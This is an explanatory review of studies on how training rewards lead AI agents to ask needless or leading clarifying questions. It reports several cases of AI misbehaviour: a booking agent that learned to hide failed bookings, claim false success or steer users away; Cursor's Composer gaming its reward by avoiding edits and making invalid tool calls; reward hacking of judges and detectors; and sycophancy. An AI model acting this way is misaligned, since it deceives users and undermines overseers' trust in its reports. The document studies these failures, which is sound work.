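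In one experiment, a model judge rewarded needless clarifying questions. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. The model wrote 16 candidate replies for each conversation. Another copy of the same model acted as the judge and scored each candidate on how closely it matched the real reply in meaning and how much of the real reply's information it contained.

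The judge's scores rose steadily during training. By the end, the model averaged about 1.8 out of 2 when it could reason before replying. But human annotators never preferred its replies to the real ones, and it had become much worse at predicting what people had said. Gandhi and colleagues list the tricks it had learned, among them very long replies, needless repetition of details from the conversation and "superfluous clarifying questions". When they filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, the model learned others.

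This is direct evidence that unnecessary clarifying questions can earn reward from a model judge. It is weak evidence about agents, because the trained model was imitating human speakers in a dialogue and had no user to help or task to complete. The judge also scored resemblance to a known reply, not approval. Gandhi and colleagues don't report how common the questions were or how the model worded them. The tricks worked less well against Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, so the weakness of the original three-billion-parameter judge may have been part of the problem.

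### The agent that hid failed bookings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) reports the closest known case of an agent learning to ask questions because they protect its approval. It examines training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of paid annotators' judgments.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model held conversations with simulated users, and another language model predicted how each user would rate every message from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies labelled good or bad and doesn't need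 pairs of replies. They repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

The conversations came from four environments with about 128,000 starting points in total. In one, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as gambling or drug use. In another, they asked for advice on whether to try something risky. In a third, they asked political questions that revealed their own views. The fourth was a booking service for flights, hotels, restaurants and events. The model learned to encourage the temptations, play down the risks and agree with even extreme political views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had shown almost none of them outside the advice task.

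Only the booking task involves an agent with a tool. In a typical conversation, a user wants tickets to a Broadway show as an anniversary present. The agent asks for the date, the theatre and the number of tickets, and the user answers. The agent then calls the booking tool, which returns an error because the database is down. The user can't see the error. The agent writes the next message, and the simulated user rates it.

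The agent's rating tended to fall when it mentioned the error, so it learned in training to avoid mentioning it. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it cast doubt on the plan with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?", or carried on as if nothing had happened and asked the user for more information.

By the measure used earlier, the agent's request for more information had almost no value, because the user had already given the details the agent needed and no answer could repair the database. The same request might be a good clarification question in another conversation. It could still protect the agent's rating here, because it left the user thinking that the booking was under way. One of the measures Williams and colleagues defined, omission, covers asking for further details or confirmation without mentioning that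 the tool had failed.

Both kinds of question spread because of how users rated them, not because of what the agent could do with the answers. The experiment is direct evidence that this can happen. Neither kind is approval-seeking in the strict sense, because neither spread by drawing agreement. The question about the weather invites the user to answer "no" and give up the plan, while the request for details invites no particular answer and only delays the bad news. It remains an inference that ratings have the same effect on the choice between "inactive accounts or duplicates?" and "Shall I go ahead?"

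The set-up also made hiding the error unusually attractive. The tool failed every time. The agent was instructed to give users a great experience and told that they would not know about an error unless it mentioned one. The simulated rater was told that the user didn't like errors. In a real service, most bookings succeed, and users find out within days if one fails. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the environments are unrealistic and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would.

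### A small minority of users can be enough

In the main experiments, every simulated user gave ratings that the model could exploit. Williams and colleagues changed this in the therapy environment, where some users wanted encouragement and others wanted to be told to stop. Even when only 2% wanted encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from notes about their character and to encourage only them, while treating everyone else appropriately.

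The model also learned to use an arbitrary cue. In one variant, the groups differed only in whether the notes suggested a liking for red or for blue, and the model still learned to tell them apart. In another, the notes and opening messages gave no clue, so the model had to work out from the conversation who would reward encouragement. It behaved harmfully towards 75% of the susceptible users and 20% of the others.

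A clarifying agent could learn a similar distinction. It might ask neutral questions when users write careful instructions, but ask an empty "Shall I go ahead?" when users seem rushed and reward a quick check. On average, its questions would look acceptable. The experiment did not test this, since all the booking users disliked errors equally, but it shows that reward from a small group can be enough to shape how a model treats that group.

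### Safeguards that backfired

One of the two safeguards Williams and colleagues tried was mixing standard safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. But it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without the safety data, training on user ratings often changed those scores little or not at all.

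The other safeguard was a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, which filtered out harmful conversations before the trained model could learn from them. The researchers tried filters based on a general instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, as well as a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. The filters often helped, but none was clearly best.

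On the booking task, filtering changed the form of the deception. The agent stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking. The filter's input included the tool's error, and its instructions stated that hiding errors from the user counts as deception, but steering still got through often enough for the agent to learn it.

Part of the explanation may be that a question doesn't assert anything, so a filter that looks for false or harmful statements will tend to let it through. A judge can check the false statement "Your tickets are booked" against the log, but "Are you sure you want to travel in this weather?" is something a considerate travel agent might ask. Adding such a filter could therefore shift a dishonest agent from statements to questions. The booking result fits this explanation, but Williams and colleagues did not test it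 separately.

The model's written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. In one conversation about booking a trip to Bali, the trained model reasoned that mentioning the error would not be helpful and planned to talk about beaches instead. After training with the filter, it planned to suggest other dates and destinations, and described this as showing empathy. The researchers found similar justifications in the therapy task and called them "motivated reasoning" induced by reinforcement learning. An agent's written explanation that it asked "Shall I go ahead?" to respect the user's wishes therefore does not prove that training favoured the question for that reason.

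The experiments used models that were small by 2024 standards, though the harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Conversations in the booking task lasted only two rated turns. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further. They predicted that better training methods would make the problem worse.

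### Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

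OpenAI's tests had not detected the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a limited trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy.

The episode shows that a developer used ratings of this kind as a reward and later considered them part of the cause. It doesn't show how large a part, because the update combined several changes. OpenAI's account also covers only the model's answers, so it is unknown whether the withdrawn version had begun to prefer questions that were easy to say yes to. A later section covers how companies use other signs of approval, such as clicks on an "accept" button.

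## When task completion is the reward

A completion reward doesn't depend on how a question sounds, so it should keep agents from learning to ask empty questions. How well it does this depends on whether a task counts as done when the result matches what the user wanted or when the user glances at the result and accepts it.

### Two meanings of completion

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, define task completion strictly. They train agents on tasks such as booking business travel or handling returns. Each task comes with a starting database and a target copy that shows how it should look at the end. When the conversation ends, a program compares the agent's database with the target, ignoring details such as timestamps, and the agent succeeds only if the two match.

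In the customer records example, the target copy would show either archived accounts or deleted duplicates, depending on what the user had in mind. A yes to "Shall I go ahead?" doesn't bring the database any closer to that copy. If the reward also subtracts 1 for asking, the neutral question scores 9, the leading one 1.44 and the empty one −3, as worked out earlier. Asking nothing scores −2, so the empty question does worse by the 1 point subtracted for asking.

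The best argument against blaming completion rewards in general is that the neutral question beats the empty one by 12 points, and would do so however much users liked saying yes. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) offers some support, though its customers were simulated. It describes a method that trains an agent's questions on their consequences, without a reward model, and reports that the gain came from what the agent asked rather than from asking more.

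The looser meaning of completion is that the agent finished and the user signed off. Suppose users always accept a correct result. If the agent asked nothing, half of the users with a wrong result notice and reject it. If it asked something first, only a quarter do, because they feel they have already checked. With these invented numbers, and ignoring the few users who say no to the empty question, the two meanings give different rewards:

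| | Net expected score | Correct results | Accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | −2 | 60% | 80% |
| Neutral question | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Leading question | 1.44 | 74.8% | 93.7% |
| Empty question | −3 | 60% | 90% |

Asking the empty question produces no more correct results than guessing, but one task in ten goes from rejected to accepted. In those tasks, the user accepts a wrong result because they said yes to the question earlier.

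The neutral question still scores highest, so sign-off alone doesn't make the empty question the best choice. But sign-off shrinks the gap between them from 40 percentage points to 10, and a small share of users not answering can then reverse the order. If 12% of users never answered a two-option question, and those tasks counted as unfinished, the neutral question would score 88% and the empty one 90%.

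*Is That Clear?* somewhat supports the assumption that people check less after being asked a question, but nobody appears to have measured whether saying yes early on makes users accept more wrong results. A user's sign-off is also an approval reward, so the evidence about raters who accept wrong answers applies to it too.

### How a question gets its share of the credit

Even a strict check affects which questions an agent asks only through a long training process. In Zeng and colleagues' set-up, a program loads the starting database and gives the agent the company's rules and tools. The simulated user receives a description of what it wants and writes the first message. The agent then either calls a tool, which changes the database or returns an error, or writes a reply, which the simulated user answers. The conversation ends when the simulated user signals that it is satisfied, when the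 exchange goes irrecoverably off course, or after 50 turns. The program runs each task eight times, scores the final database from each attempt, and reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average.

The usual algorithm for this last step, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives every turn in an attempt the same credit. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that asking for a missing date gets the same credit as repeating a failed search. So when an agent asks "Shall I go ahead?" and then guesses, training reinforces the question as much as the guess if the guess happens to be right, and discourages both if it is wrong.

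These effects cancel out if the alternative is guessing without asking, since both succeed 60% of the time. By Reflection AI's growth formula, the empty question then stays about as common as before. If some attempts include the neutral question, they raise the group's average, and both the empty question and the silent guess become rarer. A strict completion reward can thus train out empty questions, but only if the agent sometimes tries a better one.

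Zeng and colleagues refine the credit for each turn by adding an extra penalty when a step moves the database further from the target or breaks a company rule. This helps with careless actions, but a question does not change the database, so their formula gives it no separate correction.

Bao and colleagues show that it is hard to teach an agent to ask good questions by rewarding task completion. They replaced sentences in a simulated user's replies with a marker for inaudible speech, while the simulated user carried on as if the agent had heard everything. An agent trained on complete replies completed 53.9% of retail tasks, but only 41.2% when 40% of sentences were masked. Training on masked replies did not help, with 39.2% of tasks completed, and training on a mix of masked and complete replies brought no improvement beyond chance variation.

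Asking more questions also did little to improve task success. When Bao and colleagues told the agent on booking tasks that replies might be incomplete, it asked after masked replies five times as often, but success changed by less than two points. They also took 150 conversations in which masking seemed to have removed a needed detail and replayed them from that point. A single request to repeat the reply recovered 41% of the gain from restoring the full reply, though only 25% in the cases that passed an audit. Asking whenever something was masked recovered 12%.

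A bonus for questions that repaired a gap did not work because it gave a signal different from the task reward in only 2–7% of the groups of attempts. Bao and colleagues got better results by comparing turns from different attempts that had reached the same situation, as described in notes the agent wrote for itself. With 40% masking, their smaller model then completed 76.8% of booking tasks, compared with 72.0% with GRPO. It asked more questions than the agents trained by other methods but needed fewer user replies per conversation. This suggests that the problem is partly how training distributes credit, rather than completion as a goal.

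### When questions are free

Zeng and colleagues' database check doesn't penalize questions, so asking an empty question scores the same as guessing. An agent can also ask "Do you mean inactive accounts or duplicates?", get the answer it needs, and then ask "Shall I go ahead?" It still earns full marks, so the reward doesn't discourage the second question.

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to shorten detailed software and research tasks into vague requests, cutting the software descriptions from 194 words to 11 on average. The agent received only the vague request, and a simulated user with access to the full description answered its questions. In a preliminary experiment with no reward or penalty for asking, the agent asked 4.65 questions per task, of which 51% were good. A penalty for poor questions reduced the total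 to 0.81 per task and raised the share of good ones to 90%.

The penalty also reduced the number of good questions the agent asked, from 2.39 per task to 0.72. A high share of an agent's questions can therefore be good even when it no longer asks about everything it needs to know.

When Sun and colleagues rewarded only task success, the agent's questions stayed mostly as they were. They scored a conversation as good if no question demanded much effort from the user and the agent did not guess wrong without asking. On the software tasks, where the agent had to find the functions that needed changing, this score went from 43.7% before training to 42.5% after. On the research tasks, it rose from 37.6% to 39.6%. They describe a gradual decline during training, but the final scores suggest that this reward did little to improve the questions, rather than making them worse, as the argument about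 equal credit would predict.

Completion rewards can also discourage questions that are worth asking. One of Zeng and colleagues' sample rulebooks requires the agent to summarize each change and get an explicit yes before making it. The final check covers only the database, so an agent that makes the right change without confirming gets the same score. Bao and colleagues report that their agents acted without confirmation after training, and note that their rewards don't measure whether an agent confirms first. This is direct evidence of a shift away from confirmations, and it suggests that completion rewards don't always increase requests for approval. That shift can still hurt users, for example when an agent deletes 4,000 accounts without asking.

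### Paying for questions that take little effort

Sun and colleagues' remedy was to add a reward based on how hard a question is for the user to answer. After each question, the simulated user puts it in one of three classes:

- Low effort: the full task description contains the answer.
- Medium effort: the description doesn't contain the answer, and the user thinks about it before replying "I don't know".
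- High effort: the user would have to do extra work to find the answer, such as reading documentation or exploring the code.

An attempt earns a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort. It loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. A similar component covers the user's stated preferences, such as a preference for short questions. The training program adds these amounts to the task score and limits the total to between 0 and 1.

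The bonus for "low effort" questions covers fewer questions than those that are easy to say yes to, because the user must already know the answer as part of what they want. "Do you mean inactive accounts or duplicates?" is one that qualifies. The bonus is also small, and an attempt gets it only once, however many questions it contains.

"Shall I go ahead?" would probably qualify for the bonus too, since someone who asked for a clean-up wants one. Only the task score can then distinguish the empty question from the neutral one. Suppose a correct clean-up scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and an attempt without questions gets no bonus. Because the reward is cut off at 1, the bonus adds nothing to successful attempts but gives failed ones 0.05. The neutral question earns 1 on average, the leading question 0.76, the empty question 0.62 and no question 0.60. The agent therefore has a small incentive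 to ask an empty question instead of none, and a much stronger incentive to ask the neutral one.

The measure Sun and colleagues used to evaluate their agents has a larger gap. It counts an agent that guesses wrong without asking anything as demanding high effort, because the user has to find and fix the mistake, but counts an agent that asks one low-effort question and then makes the same mistake as demanding little. Training directly on this measure would reward agents for asking an empty question before every risky guess.

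The penalties create a different problem. Before deleting accounts, an agent might need to ask whether any of them are involved in a legal dispute. The user may have to call a colleague to find out, so asking lowers the agent's score by 0.5, half the score for a perfect result. The penalty is the same whether the answer would save a minute's work or prevent a disaster. The user's effort matters, but a fixed penalty favours questions that are easy to answer over questions that are worth the effort.

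In the experiments, the agent mostly got better at asking questions. After training, it asked a question in every software task with a vague request, up from half, and seldom asked when the request was precise. Medium-effort questions first became more common and then rarer. Adding the extra rewards barely changed the task score on the software tasks, compared with training on task success alone.

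Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work on software problems with the trained agent, the original model and GPT-5. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants thought it asked about the right number in 79%. They also reported more high-effort questions from it than from the other two, so the burden on real users was greater than the simulated user had indicated. Some participants complained of generic or repeated questions.

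People gave the trained agent an overall satisfaction score of 3.75, close to GPT-5's 3.79 and above the original model's 3.45. Yet it solved 71% of the problems, compared with 85% for GPT-5 and 70% for the original model. The study was small, and people may have benefited from being asked questions. But a developer who counted a satisfied user as a completed task would have overestimated how much the agent had improved at solving problems.

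### Exploiting the simulated user

A strict check verifies the result but not how the agent obtained the information behind it. Zeng and colleagues suspected that agents learn phrasings that draw extra hints or favourable replies from one particular simulated user. To test this, they trained the same 32-billion-parameter model twice with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user. They set the simulated user's temperature, which controls how varied its replies are, to 0.1 in one run, making the replies highly predictable, and to 1.0 in the other.

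The agent trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents with a different simulated user, GPT-4.1. On retail tasks, the first agent's success peaked after about 600–700 training steps and then fell sharply, though its training reward stayed high. The agent trained with the more varied user held steady or improved, and eventually overtook it. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, the first agent did not decline, so a developer who tested only with the training simulator would have missed the problem.

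This is direct evidence that an agent can become too specialized to its simulated user even when a program checks every result. It doesn't prove that the agent learned manipulative questions. Zeng and colleagues did not report which phrasings the agent learned or test it with people. The effect is also not always this clear. In a small experiment by Bao and colleagues with two other simulators, agents at first did better with the simulator they had trained with, but the advantage later reversed.

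A simple case shows how an empty question could profit from such a quirk. Suppose that some simulated users answer "Shall I go ahead?" with "Yes, archive the inactive accounts", because they have the full task description in front of them. If a share *h* of them volunteer the detail, the expected score of the empty question is:

9*h* − 3(1 − *h*) = 12*h* − 3

The empty question scores better on average than asking nothing, which scores −2, once more than one in twelve replies contains the detail. If every reply contains it, the empty question scores 9, the same as the neutral one. The agent could then learn to rely on the empty question, even though real users may just say "yes" without giving the detail.

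Deng and colleagues warned of over-helpful simulated users for this reason, and the risk remains with newer models. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* that GPT-5.6-Sol, when playing a user, conveyed the task accurately but wrote unusually polished and exhaustive messages. Only 10.2% of its conversations passed as human with at least one of three automatic detectors.

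Gul and colleagues trained a simulated user, UserLM-2.0, to cover the task while sounding natural. It produced usable conversations 46.2% of the time, against 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. At first they rewarded the simulator for fooling a fixed detector, but it gamed the detector, reaching the maximum score within 75 training steps by writing fewer, much longer messages. They then had to retrain the detector every 25 steps. Realistic simulated users are becoming available, but more than half of UserLM-2.0's conversations are still unusable, and Gul and colleagues have not shown that agents trained with it ask better questions.

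### Do simulated users say yes as people do?

The leading question "You mean the inactive accounts, right?" does harm when people agree with it even though they want something else. Survey researchers call this tendency acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that it shifts people's answers by around 10%. If only 10% of the users who want duplicates deleted said yes, instead of the 60% in the example, the leading question would score 7.44, not far below the neutral question's 9. The 60% is an assumption, though people in a hurry may well agree more readily than survey respondents.

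Braun tested whether language models share the tendency. He gave five models legal texts and asked about them either neutrally ("Valid" or "Void"?) or as a yes/no question ("Is this clause valid?"). In English, the yes/no form made all five choose the negative answer more often, by 31% to 203%. When he asked whether they *disagreed*, four of the five again said "no" more often, although "no" now meant agreement, so the bias was toward the word itself. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish. None of the models is newer than January 2025.

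Newer models differ in their yes-no biases. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models about moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, varying the wording, the order of the options and their labels. This separated a preference for the word "yes" or "no" from a preference for the affirmative verdict, however it was labelled. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a preference of −0.70 towards the word "no" and almost none towards either verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no preference for either word, but a preference of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. An agent could therefore face a reluctant user or an agreeable one depending on which model the developer chose to simulate the user.

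*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) is the work closest to leading questions and covers 106 models. Parikh described everyday decisions, such as naming a cat, and asked either "Is Luna the better choice?" or "Luna is the better choice, right?" Asking about both options in turn ensured that a model's preference for one of them could not explain the result. Adding "right?" *lowered* agreement by 7.1 percentage points on average. The drop was 1.4 points when the question named both options, and 17.0 points when "Should I go with Luna?" became "I should go with Luna, right?"

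The effect behind this average differed between older and newer models. With the first wording, older models tended to agree slightly more often when the question included "right?" and newer ones less often, from +4 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo to −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol. DeepSeek's models did not follow this trend. DeepSeek-V3.2, the simulated user in Zeng and colleagues' training runs, agreed 21 points more often with "right?", while GPT-4.1, the simulated user in their cross-check, agreed 16 points less often. If these models behaved the same way when playing customers, "right?" questions would have made the customer more likely to agree in training but less likely to in the cross-check. That would be consistent with the drop in retail scores, though nobody has checked whether the agent asked such questions.

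None of these three studies used a model to simulate a user who has their own goal. A simulated user told to want duplicates deleted may say so however the agent words its question. In that case the leading question scores 9, the same as the neutral one, and a strict completion reward gives the agent no reason to avoid it. The leading question starts to cause harm after release, when some people say yes out of haste.

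Suppose instead that the simulated user resists "right?". It always objects when the agent is wrong, but also says no in 20% of the cases where the agent is right. The leading question then scores 5.4, and training favours the neutral wording. But this apparent safeguard depends on how the simulator reacts to one phrase. In Parikh's tests, "maybe?" drew 21–30 points more agreement than "right?", depending on the wording. Stating a preference without a tag ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?") raised agreement by 24 points on average, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models.

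Under a sign-off reward, an agent trained with such a simulator could learn to replace "You mean the inactive accounts, right?" with "I've settled on the inactive accounts. Is that the better choice?" The second version is just as leading, so a developer who counted only tag questions like "right?" would wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

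## When users' clicks in deployed products become the reward

How a simulated user reacts to "right?" depends on which language model simulates the user. A company with a popular product can avoid this dependence by training on the responses it already collects from real users. But a click on "approve" shows only that the user let the agent continue. The user may have understood the question and agreed, or may just have wanted to dismiss it.

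### What a click records

When an agent stops to ask, the product can log the user's choice, how long they took, whether they edited the result and whether they later undid it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, logs each permission decision with a timestamp, the tool's name and either "accept" or "reject". It also logs the source of the decision, such as a setting, a one-off choice or a permanent choice by the user, so an "accept" can come from a rule the user set weeks ago. Anthropic describes the log as a way to analyse usage and costs, which doesn't imply that the company trains models on it.

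Cursor, which makes a code editor, does train on such clicks. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average:

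0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate. If both percentages are relative and programmers typed as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so training mostly removed suggestions that people would have rejected.

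This reward suits code suggestions, because people who accept one usually want the code, but it would suit questions badly. No company is known to score its agent's questions this way, but the customer records example illustrates the problem. In it, 97% of users said yes to "Shall I go ahead?" and 82.8% said yes to "You mean the inactive accounts, right?" A product that counts only "accept" and "reject" would give the neutral question 0, because it offers two options and neither is a yes.

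| | Users who say yes | Average click reward | Net expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | – | 0 | 9 |
| Leading question | 82.8% | 0.58 | 1.44 |
| Empty question | 97% | 0.72 | −3 |

The click reward ranks the three questions in reverse order of their worth. Suppose the product instead counted picking either option in the neutral question as an acceptance, but still counted a "no" to the other two questions as a rejection. If everyone answered, the neutral question would earn 0.75 and score slightly higher than the other two. The ranking therefore depends on how the logging code counts clicks, which its programmers may have decided without thinking about questions at all.

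This reward also penalizes the agent when a user's refusal is useful. When a user says no to "This will permanently delete 4,000 accounts; continue?", the question has prevented a serious mistake, but the agent earns −0.25. If the user had carelessly agreed, it would have earned 0.75. The reward therefore encourages the agent to ask when a yes is nearly certain and not to ask when a no is likely.

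Products also have to decide how to score a user who doesn't respond. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source example of training on clicks, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. This is reasonable for code that appears while someone is typing. But the same rule would count an agent's question as rejected if the user spent 11 seconds working out which customer records were duplicates before answering.

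### The coding agent that put off risky edits

Cursor has reported that training on its users' responses taught its coding agent, Composer, to ask questions for the wrong reason. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues that Cursor published in March 2026, describes the training process. Cursor releases a version of the model to users, collects billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from their interactions, and turns the users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it and releases it again. The cycle takes about five hours.

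Jackson and colleagues chose this method because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made. At one point, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that "the incentive never reverses". Without a correction, Composer would have edited less and less.

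Jackson and colleagues write that Composer recognized it wouldn't be punished, though reinforcement can produce the same behaviour without that understanding. They don't publish the reward function, but the customer records example shows one way such an incentive could arise. Suppose a product scores only the changes an agent makes, at +10 for a right one and −20 for a wrong one. Archiving on a guess earns −2 on average, while stopping to ask earns 0, whether the question is "Shall I go ahead?" or "Do you mean inactive accounts or duplicates?" The second, neutral question earns more only if the reward also credits it for the edits that follow the answer.

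Cursor noticed the problem because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code. It changed the reward function, which stabilized the behaviour, but has not explained the change. It also fixed a similar problem with tool calls. Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor began to score these calls as failures.

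This is the main case of a deployed agent learning to ask questions because of how the company scored users' responses. By Cursor's account, though, asking helped Composer's score by postponing risk, and nothing suggests that Composer was trying to get users to say yes. Composer resembles the booking agent that asked for more details after its tool had failed, because in both cases asking kept a bad result out of the score for a while. Some of Composer's questions may have been useful, but Jackson and colleagues don't report how it worded them, how users answered or whether the answers improved later edits.

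Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking riskier but also easier to detect. People who want their work done object when the agent doesn't do it, in effect reporting each exploit as a bug. Those objections exposed the problem here because the editing rate would otherwise have fallen steeply. A switch from neutral to leading questions would be harder to notice. The agent would still edit as often, and users who had agreed too quickly might take a while to find the mistake or might blame themselves.

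Cursor expects its agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. Feedback will then be rarer, but users will judge a finished result rather than a single edit. The reward could therefore better reflect how much a clarifying question helped. It would also depend more on the user's sign-off, which people may give without checking the work.

### How much a yes tells

If a product did reward agreement, the effect would depend on how carefully people decide whether to agree. The best figures come from permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them. In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) found that users of the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved 97.1% of requests in a one-week sample. Kiro asked before 15.8% of its tool calls, and in 13.4%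 of sessions users had switched the prompts off from the start.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most commands are routine. If 97% of them were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97%. Finding out whether people are paying attention requires showing them a command they should refuse.

Anthropic studied 1,053 paid professional testers as they worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run that command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

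Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, a classifier that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

These rates give a rough idea of how weakly a yes indicates that a command is safe. Suppose users approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, and one command in 100 is dangerous. After a yes, the chance that the command is dangerous falls from 1% to 0.89%. Late in a session, when users approve about 95% of dangerous commands, it falls only to 0.98%. If each yes gave a reward of 1, the average reward would be about 0.11 lower for a dangerous command than for a safe one, and only 0.02 lower late in a session.

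Both companies were introducing automated approval when they published these figures, so they had a reason to present manual approval as unreliable. The testers' own files were not at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The drop over the session may have causes other than fatigue. For example, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

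A larger difficulty is that permission prompts are not questions the model chose to ask. The plans Claude Code presents for approval are closer to confirmation requests written by the model, and users reject them 39% of the time. Some of these rejections may just be requests for changes, but the same users who routinely approve commands evidently object when they see something that bears on what they want. A developer who applied the 97% approval rate to an agent's own questions could badly overestimate how readily people agree.

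Even when the software decides when to show a permission prompt, the model can write part of it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around a model, points out that the model writes the description in an approval request, so a dangerous command can come with a calm explanation. It recommends that the software show its own warning before the model's words. Joshi drew on building one such program and testing ten others, and didn't measure how descriptions affect users. But if a company rewarded approvals, reassuring descriptions could spread in the same way as leading questions.

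Users also approve things they can't judge. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. The collection includes only reported problems, so it can't show how often people approve blindly.

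### What users say about their own approvals

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests began to look alike. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

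However, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. Approval of a deletion may therefore mean more than approval to read a file, and a reward that treats the two alike discards that difference. These figures are self-reported by volunteers, and Salerno and colleagues think the share who have become less careful is probably higher than reported.

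They conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, and that products shouldn't treat it as evidence of what a user prefers. Their recommendation is for systems that learn which permissions to grant automatically, but the reasoning applies equally to training. If users said yes all fifty times an agent asked "Shall I go ahead?", they would appear to appreciate the question, even if they were approving out of habit.

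Rejections are ambiguous too, because a user may object to a single action or to the whole approach. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits. Salerno and colleagues note that agents look for alternatives by design, so this episode doesn't show an effect of training. But if training penalized each rejection, an agent could learn to stop asking, because that avoids the penalty as surely as asking something better.

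### Why people agree with a question

Fatigue explains only some of these approvals. Others probably come from acquiescence, the tendency to agree whatever the question says. Schuman and Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) describes an experiment in which random groups of Americans answered differently worded versions of one question about the causes of crime.

In one group, about 60% agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. In another, about 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame. Because the groups were random, their opinions should have been nearly the same, but the two shares add up to 117%, so at least 17% of people must have been ready to agree with either statement. When a third group had to choose between the two causes, about 46% blamed individuals and 54% blamed social conditions.

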